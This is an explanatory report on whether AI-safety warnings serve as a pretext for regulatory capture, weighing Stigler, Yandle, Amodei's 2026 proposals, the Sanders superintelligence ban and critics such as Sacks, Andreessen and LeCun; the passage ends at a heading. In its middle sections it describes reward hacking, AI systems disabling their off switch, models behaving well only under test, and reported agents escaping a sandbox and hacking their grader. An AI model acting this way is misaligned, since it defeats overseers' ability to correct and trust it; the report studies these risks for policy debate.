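# Is AI safety a pretext for regulation? The arguments and the evidence

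## What the dispute is about

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, and many of them want laws to prevent it. Critics reply that the warnings are a pretext for winning favourable rules, selling products or drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower improvement of AI models, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check on it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, answered that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI should slow down without asking Washington for anything. If they did not, he wrote in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), "we'll know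 this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Amodei followed on 30 November with principles for legislation, and Sacks this time made that accusation outright, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. Congress may soon have to choose between the two positions. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses in January and that their leaders want a bill.

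### The basic terms

AI safety is research and policy that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. This report deals mostly with severe harm from advanced systems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, that need not threaten humanity's survival. For example, Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a catastrophe that humanity would survive. People on both sides switch between "existential" and "catastrophic", which causes much confusion, since someone may find Amodei's scenario quite plausible and extinction far-fetched.

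A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An incumbent is a company already established in a market. Frontier developers are incumbents, but so is the chipmaker Nvidia, and incumbents do not all want the same law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Trump that there has been too much alarm about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*.

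An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone may download, run and modify. Customers can run it on their own machines, often for less money and without paying its developer a subscription. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A critic will see that figure as a reason for American companies to want rules that their cheaper rivals cannot meet. People who work on AI safety see it as a reason to worry about open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can also remove its safeguards.

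### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. "The Theory of Economic Regulation", a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler, gave the idea much of its standing. Stigler treated regulation as something bought and sold, whereas at the time it was commonly seen as a government remedy for markets that fail the public. Unlike a company, the state can take people's money without their consent and forbid them to trade. An industry with enough political influence can therefore get subsidies, barriers against new entrants, restraints on substitute products or fixed prices from politicians in return for votes and money. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

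Voters put up with rules that benefit a few companies at their expense because each voter loses so little. If a rule costs a million customers one dollar each and brings ten companies $100,000 each, no customer will give up an afternoon to fight it, but every company will pay a lobbyist to defend it. Mancur Olson set out this logic in 1965, and the law professor Gregory Dickinson applies it to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He expects laws that single out a technology to favour the largest companies in it.

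Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, on which trucks competed poorly. But states with better-surfaced roads also allowed heavier trucks, as a government worried about road damage would, so the limits reflected a real hazard as well as the interests of farmers and railways. Stigler also granted that governments impose some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, on industries that gain nothing from it. His "as a rule" describes a tendency, so quoting him does not settle whom a particular AI bill would favour.

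In everyday speech, "capture" often suggests a different process, in which an agency starts out serving the public but is gradually won over by the industry it regulates. Over the years the industry supplies its information, its recruits and the jobs its officials hope to get next, until the agency sees everything from the industry's side. The political scientist Marver Bernstein described this decline in 1955. In Stigler's account, the industry itself asks the legislature for regulation in a form that suits it, so it doesn't need to corrupt anyone.

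Critics mainly accuse the AI companies of seeking new regulation for their own benefit. The United States had no federal regulator with power over frontier models for them to corrupt; Amodei was asking Congress to create such powers. So the evidence is more likely to be in bills, amendments and lobbying records than in lenient decisions by officials. The concern about corrupted watchdogs does apply in part to independent evaluators, the outside bodies that test a company's models or inspect its safety practices. Conrad Stosz, who once led the federal government's AI testing centre and now works for an evaluator, told the Los Angeles Times that the companies want to write their own auditing terms and pick who grades them. Such an arrangement could make evaluations lenient without any regulator being involved.

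### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in 1983 that regulation tends to last when it is supported both by people who think it is right and by people who profit from it. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in many parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for one day a week. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public. The bootleggers have money at stake and will spend some of it to keep the law in place.

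This can happen without anyone lying, because the Baptist believes what he says and the bootlegger doesn't have to say anything. The two don't have to meet. The bootlegger's profit is also not evidence of whether drinking is harmful.

*Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, a 1981 book by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes another case, from American clean-air law. Environmental groups wanted every new coal-fired power station to fit scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from the smoke. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted this too, because power stations could otherwise have cut their emissions by buying cleaner coal from the west. The sulphur harmed people's lungs regardless of who sold the coal, but the producers' interest helps explain why the law took a form that cost more than necessary.

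The Baptists-and-bootleggers model fits AI, except that the Baptist and the bootlegger may be the same person. An executive can believe that AI is dangerous and also hold a fortune in shares whose value depends on how AI is regulated. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of these safety views are "very genuinely held", but that commercial considerations are also a major factor. The model also has a weakness that its users tend to overlook. Almost every law benefits somebody, so it is easier to find a bootlegger than to show that he brought the law about.

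### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls AI safety a pretext may be making any of four claims:

- The sincerity claim is that those who warn do not believe their warnings.
- The promotion claim is that the warnings are prominent because powerful interests gain from them, whether or not the speakers believe them.
- The effect claim is that the proposed rules would favour large companies, whatever anyone's motive.
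- The falsity claim is that the danger is not real, or is far smaller than stated.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other three are false. For example, an executive might privately think the danger is nonsense and repeat the warnings only to keep his engineers' respect. The sincerity claim would be true of him, but the danger could still exist, newspapers could have learned of it from university scientists, and the resulting law could burden only very large companies like his own.

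Or suppose a researcher has warned honestly and correctly for ten years to almost no audience, and then an investor in a large AI company pays to publicize her warnings widely because he expects a law that will hurt the company's rivals. The promotion claim is then true, but the investor is wrong about the law, because the bill that passes exempts small developers entirely.

The effect claim can be true even if nobody intended the effect. Suppose an accident draws attention to a real danger, and a legislator with no ties to the industry responds by requiring an audit that costs every developer $5 million a year. The audit would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with revenue of $10 billion, and half from a start-up with revenue of $10 million. Ya Libnan reports that Sacks made this kind of complaint about Amodei's plan, saying that the big labs can absorb fixed costs. Amodei had written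 in August, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that whether regulation helps large companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He is right on that narrow point, and a reader can test the effect claim against the text of a bill without knowing anyone's motives.

A case from 1942 illustrates the falsity claim. The physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and his colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it would not. Teller was sincere, no powerful interest spread his worry, and no law came of it, but the worry was false.

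In practice, people combine these claims. Trump, who has called the talk of risks to humanity a "hoax", makes the falsity claim and perhaps the sincerity claim too. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Los Angeles Times that the top companies are building a wall around their market and "using the safety as the reason". That is close to the promotion claim, and it leaves open whether AI is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he feared that companies could not control what they were building. He still fears this, but he is also suspicious of the companies' recent warnings, which he thinks use up political will that might otherwise produce something useful.

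### Motive and truth

Rejecting a statement because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. An insurance salesman has a motive for saying that houses burn down, but the statement is still true. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Amodei's financial stake justifies some scepticism about his motives when he calls for regulation. That seems fair, but his financial stake is not evidence that AI is harmless.

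A speaker's motive matters when the evidence is their word, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a serious danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert would warn nine times in ten if the danger were real and one time in ten if it were not, so her warning multiplies the odds by nine and raises the reader's estimate to 50%. A company that profits from warnings might issue one nine times in ten if the danger were real and six times in ten if it were not, so its warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the estimate to about 14%. If the company would warn in any case, its warning leaves the estimate at 10%. In general, a self-serving motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it is no reason to lower the original estimate.

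Evidence that others can check, such as an experiment that a university can repeat, should not be discounted because of who produced it. But some of what the companies report concerns models they have not released, so outsiders have to trust the companies or send in an evaluator.

Sceptics of AI risk can have financial interests too. Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, says he is not worried about AI risk and runs a $3 billion AI company. LeCun's financial interest doesn't show that he is wrong, and neither does Amodei's interest in Anthropic.

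### Three positions and where they part

One camp, which includes Amodei and Alexander, holds that the danger is a real research problem that would need attention whatever AI companies stood to gain. Another, represented by Sacks, holds that the warnings are a way for companies to win regulation that protects them. Other critics say the warnings advertise AI and divert attention from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Los Angeles Times that talk of existential risk draws attention away from military systems that already help to kill people.

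Critics who distrust the companies disagree about how to restrain them. Sacks would rely on product liability and the market to discipline them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects to letting the industry police itself, but he considers an unregulated race the worst arrangement available.

The camps give different answers to six questions of fact:

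- How old is the concern? If people voiced it before there were AI companies to enrich or AI bills to shape, it did not begin as a tactic. Companies could still be promoting an old worry for new reasons.
- Who shares it? The sincerity and promotion claims are hard to maintain about people with no stake in the outcome.
- Do the companies act as if they believed it? The useful evidence here is a costly signal, an act that is expensive for someone who does not hold the belief it expresses. Giving up revenue can be one. An essay is cheap.
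- What have the companies lobbied for? A company may praise regulation in general and fight the bill in front of it, or support a weak federal law for the sake of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.
- Whom would the rules favour? A good deal depends on the compute threshold, the legal line above which a model or its developer comes under a rule. Lawmakers set it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, whose total in training measures a model's scale. A high line leaves small developers out of the law, and a low one brings them in, along with its fixed costs.
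- Have outsiders confirmed the warnings? This bears most directly on the falsity claim, which no amount of evidence about motives can decide.

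## The case that the danger is a real research problem

The case for taking the danger seriously is an argument about how companies build and use AI systems. Readers can check it without trusting the people who make it, though sceptics dispute every step. Developers can't yet specify what they want from a system in a form that a machine reliably learns. A capable system with a wrong goal will do better at that goal if it collects resources and keeps people from switching it off. Tests may not reveal this in advance, and competition leaves less time for testing.

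### Objectives are hard to specify

Programmers choose a score for a modern AI model, and a training process adjusts the model's parameters until the score goes up, so they don't write its behaviour line by line. The score stands in for what the programmers want, but a model can raise it by doing something else. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners and rewarded it for points, assuming that a program that earned more points would also finish the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

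Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that if a score depends on only some of the things people care about, a program that maximizes it will often push the others to extremes for a slightly higher score. For example, a scheduler scored only on delivery times will burn any amount of fuel and deprive drivers of any amount of sleep to make deliveries slightly faster.

Sceptics doubt that this carries over to language models, because the boat program contained nothing about the purpose of a race, while a chatbot asked to speed up deliveries can answer that nobody wants exhausted drivers. Proponents agree, but reply that a model may represent what people want without having been trained to pursue it, since training rewards whatever the graders approve, including work that only looks right. Research on closing this gap is called alignment. Amodei cites an incident in July 2026,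 when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them.

### Wrong goals and the off switch

Suppose a system gets one point for finishing a task, and there is a 5% chance that somebody switches it off first. Its expected score is 0.95. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 1, so any process that selects for high scores will favour disabling the switch unless doing so lowers the score by more than 0.05. This holds whatever the task is, even if the system has no fear of death or dislike of people. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. Money, computing power and spare copies also help with most tasks. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different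 final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

In a 2016 paper, "The Off-Switch Game", Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out a case in which the robot leaves the switch alone. Their robot does not know the value to the human, u, of its planned action, and u can be negative. If the robot acts, it can expect E[u], the average of u. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits and lets a human who knows u decide, the human allows the action when u is positive and presses the switch when u is negative. The robot can then expect E[max(u, 0)], which is never worse than acting or shutting down. If the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6. But waiting has no advantage if the robot is already certain of u, and it can be the worse choice if the human often decides wrongly. Nobody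 has shown how to give a frontier model this kind of uncertainty reliably.

Critics dispute the premise that an AI system would pursue any goal so single-mindedly. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people want to dominate because of how they evolved, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce that drive. Proponents answer that the arithmetic above uses only a score and doesn't depend on such a drive. But it does assume a system that plans ahead to maximize something, and it is an open question whether language models do that.

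Amodei partly agrees with the sceptics here. In his January 2026 essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called this picture of a system with one narrow goal a "hidden assumption" of the pessimists. In *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the pessimists had argued carefully for it as a conclusion. So people who believe in the danger disagree about one of the main arguments for it.

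### What tests can miss

Suppose a company runs a model on 10,000 test tasks and it never does anything dangerous. The company can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that still allows up to about 300 dangerous failures daily. The calculation holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones, and a model that can tell tests from real use might behave well only in the tests.

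Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are sceptical of this step. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a badly built system would fail in small matters first, and that businesses do not give important work to systems that have failed at lesser work. Most technology has become safer this way, but the process works less well when a model fails before its release. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they broke out of an isolated environment, and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other public services. A sceptic can fairly reply that people noticed and nobody was hurt, which is how learning from small failures is supposed to work.

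### Competition and time

A company that spends months checking a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei calls this a race to the bottom, and he thinks it is getting worse because AI now helps build AI, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Suppose it takes three months to examine a model properly. Examiners have time to spare if a new model comes out every six months, but if AI assistance shortens the interval to two months, the developer will replace each model before they finish examining it.

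People disagree about how far AI will speed up its own development. Experiments need chips as well as code, and a model that writes better software doesn't get chip factories built faster. Sceptics also doubt that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, since customers may avoid a product that goes wrong and courts can make its maker pay. Amodei accepts that competition also creates some pressure towards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies, he says, then almost always became more interested in the practice.

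### How likely is the whole chain?

This argument has several uncertain steps, which makes it weaker than any one of them. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic, estimated the probability of each step in a version of it, assuming the earlier steps were true. He gave a 65% chance that people could build the relevant kind of planning system by 2070, and 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so. He gave 40% that such systems would be much harder to build safely than to build in a form that merely looks attractive, 65% that some would seek power in ways that do great damage, 40% that this would end in humanity permanently losing power, and 95% that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these figures gives about 5%, but he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

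A reader who puts the third figure at 4% instead of 40% gets a total of about 0.5%, while someone who is nearly sure of every step gets a total close to 100%. The figures are judgements, not measurements, but they help explain why people who accept the same outline can want very different laws.

### What the proponents want, and what they stand to gain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is at the pessimistic end of the range of opinion. He and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally. "It" is superintelligence, a system much better than people at nearly all mental work, built with anything like current methods. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide treaty against building it, and he has written that governments should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre to enforce such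 a treaty. Alarm about AI attracts readers to his work and donations to his institute.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award with LeCun, but they disagree with him about the danger. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and late in 2024 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Bengio worries most about systems that act on goals of their own. He runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that answers questions without acting in the world. Russell wants developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, as drug makers must. He researches machines that stay uncertain about what people want.

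Bengio and Russell were among more than a thousand people who asked for a six-month pause in 2023, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In October 2025 Hinton joined them in signing a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be made safely. None of the three runs a company that sells AI models, though all three have some interests of their own. Hinton was an early investor in Cohere, which sells such models, and Bengio and Russell both need research funding.

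The heads of the leading companies want development to continue under rules. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. A month later Amodei said much the same about slowing down. Such promises are easy to make while nobody expects the condition to be met. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he responded to Amodei's first essay by agreeing with it.

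All three have a lot at stake. Hassabis works for Google, which profits from AI. Altman told senators in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI, but his power depends on its success. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports interpretations of the essay ranging from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a proposal that was far too weak.

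### Amodei's two essays

Amodei saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he explains that the 2023 models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show deception and cheating, so researchers could learn from them if they had the time. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

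He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now contributes to its own development. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which he saw a swarm of agents behave like a fanatically devoted collective, with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success. The attack did little damage, but it is why he fears a swarm taking over the internet.

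Under Amodei's plan, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they could watch how it trains models as well as test the finished ones. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, Amodei would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so that America could slow down without losing its lead.

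The second essay, of 30 November, turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies, and sets out its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
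- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit resident supervisors.
- A company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. An agency such as the federal AI testing centre would set the levels, for which Amodei gives no figures.

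The waiting period is the most original of the five. As Amodei says, AI companies have used AI for years in routine jobs such as filtering data, so a ban on all self-improvement would make little sense. But he thinks no company should attempt to have a model build its successor with no human involved or able to follow what it is doing. A waiting period would give people time to study each new model before it shapes the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), much shorter than the one he wants in law.

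Amodei still rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports much of the plan but finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how he would find out that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined it. This is a good question because a pause that included China would remove the objection about China but not the one about lost benefits.

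### Proponents who attack the companies

Some of the harshest reviews of the plan came from people who think the danger is greater than Amodei does. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calls the plan a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate.

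His group also estimated how much the proposed wait would delay automation. If it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and that of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Those are middle values from very wide ranges, based on the group's own model of the future, which nobody can test yet. Still, a reader who shares Amodei's fears might expect the wait to achieve more.

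Two of his colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, object to judging models one at a time, because scientists cannot yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes their warning of "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies continue to act dangerously with official approval. Sacks also uses the phrase "regulatory capture" about Anthropic, but he fears rules that burden its competitors, while they fear rules too weak to restrain it.

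Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

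How much the bill would ban depends on its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might try to apply that definition to models already on sale. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives a narrower definition, which requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both definitions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, regardless of how well it performs other tasks.

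The bill's sponsors do not trust the companies. Sanders's office says that AI developers promised to halt if their technology outpaced their safeguards and have done nothing meaningful to keep that promise. Several employees of those developers endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. Trump, who could veto it, told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it.

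### What the ban implies for the pretext claim

Anthropic has no obvious reason to want a law under which the government could dissolve it. A large company can profit from an expensive licence that its smaller rivals can't afford, but a rule that bans the product for everyone gives it no such advantage. The Act might leave today's models on sale, depending on which definition applied, but it would end the development of more powerful ones, which investors are paying for. So it is hard to believe that Yudkowsky proposed his treaty, or Casar his bill, to serve the companies' interests.

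Critics can reply that a bill doesn't hurt the companies as long as it can't pass. That also makes the employees' endorsements weaker evidence of sincerity, since someone who signs in support of a hopeless bill risks annoying his manager but probably not his shares. The companies might even benefit, because a 60-day wait looks moderate next to a ban. thezvi, from the more worried camp, supports this point in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, which accuses Amodei of caricaturing people who are more worried than he is to look like the sensible man in the middle. But any position short of a ban looks moderate beside one, so Amodei would get that benefit whether or not he was sincere.

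Another possible answer is that politicians also gain from alarm. The Los Angeles Times reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates have rushed out AI proposals. That may well explain some of the enthusiasm in Washington, but Anthropic does not make money from votes for Sanders.

The critic can find a better answer in Yandle's Baptists. The bootlegger needs them to be sincere because their sincerity persuades the public. Campaigners for a ban could frighten voters into demanding a law, and the companies could then draft a milder one that suits them. With this answer, the critic gives up the sincerity claim about the campaigners but keeps the promotion claim. If it is right, the companies should welcome general alarm but work against strict bills.

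Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, thinks Anthropic already behaves this way. He says the one federal bill it has supported did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. Common Dreams quotes him suggesting that the matter be settled by writing the strong bill Amodei describes and having Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

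## The case that warnings are a way to win protective regulation

Many investors, some leading AI scientists and several members of the Trump administration think the large AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. They argue that warnings of catastrophe make politicians demand rules, small companies can't afford to comply, and the companies that gave the warnings keep the market. Most of these critics also think the danger is exaggerated, but their argument about competition doesn't depend on that.

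### Andreessen's essay of 2023

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's model to AI three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. His Baptists believe that AI threatens humanity, and he says they would pass a lie-detector test. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and open-source models (the critics' usual term for open-weight models).

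Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger. As evidence, he cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking law that followed the financial crisis. He writes that reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, but the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger.

The example is weaker than it looks. Some of the growth came from JPMorgan's purchases of Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008, two years before the law. Very few new banks opened in the years after the law, but two Federal Reserve economists, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimated in 2014 that at least three quarters of the decline in new banks would have happened without any new rules, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak.

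Andreessen adds that some of the Baptists are bootleggers too, because universities and campaign groups pay them to warn about AI. This doesn't fit Yandle's model well, because his bootleggers profit from the law itself. A researcher on a grant benefits from public concern and might lose her funding if a law solved the problem. She has a reason to exaggerate the danger but no reason to prefer rules that favour large companies.

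He also grants that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and argues separately that AI will not decide to kill anyone. He says it is code that people own and control, and has no more goals than a toaster. He accepts that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI, but thinks existing laws and AI-based defences can deal with them.

On a podcast a month later, Andreessen said regulation would keep competitors out because a company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", former officials on its payroll and long compliance checklists (Fortune, 2023). Bill Gurley, another venture investor, made a similar charge that September. He said the incumbents were spreading a negative message about open source because they knew it was their biggest threat (Fortune, 2023).

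### Ng and LeCun

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and taught Sam Altman at Stanford, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called licensing AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea", though SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he supports "thoughtful regulation".

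Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology companies. His reply counts against the claim that the companies invented the fear, but it doesn't answer the milder charge that they repeat honest scientists' warnings because the warnings are useful to them.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made that milder charge on 29 October, when he wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He added that Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. In the post, as quoted in DailyAI, he argued that if regulation killed open models, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control everyone's "entire digital diet".

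But LeCun did not accuse the three executives of lying, though in the same post he praised Meta for "not lying about AI existential risk", which seems to imply that some other company was. VentureBeat reports that Ng had used the word "lying" about Big Tech, and quotes LeCun calling it "a big word that I haven't used". LeCun thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong, and had a "superiority complex" that made them trust only themselves with AI. If he is right, protective rules need no bootlegger, because an executive who sincerely thinks that only careful companies should have powerful AI will ask for rules that keep others out.

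### The charge reaches the White House

Vice President J. D. Vance made this argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He advised governments to ask whether safety rules requested by a massive incumbent would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a sensible question, but a rule can benefit both, as happened with scrubbers on power stations.

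In May 2025 Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on his podcast that Anthropic habitually presented potentially legitimate concerns in the most sensational way. He suspected an "agenda", according to the partisan website Freedom Bunker. In October, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a speech calling AI "a real and mysterious creature", Sacks responded that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

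Clark called the attack "perplexing". Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose safety information and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark said the company backed the law only because Congress had failed to act, and that it would have preferred a single federal standard. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help the whole industry.

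A week after Sacks's post, Amodei answered in a statement on Anthropic's website. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

The exemption is the better of these two answers. Most of the start-ups that buy Anthropic's models do not train competing ones. A law that kept out rival model makers would raise the prices these customers pay Anthropic.

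Some people outside Anthropic also doubted Sacks's account of its motives. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This journalist's impression is some evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't bear on whether the rules would favour Anthropic.

LeCun returned to the subject in November 2025, after Anthropic published a report on a cyberattack in which, it said, AI did nearly all the work. Senator Chris Murphy had responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models. The attackers had used Anthropic's own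 closed model, but an attack of this kind can still become an argument against open models, because a closed model's developer can at least cut off a criminal's account.

### A motor-vehicle office and a cartel

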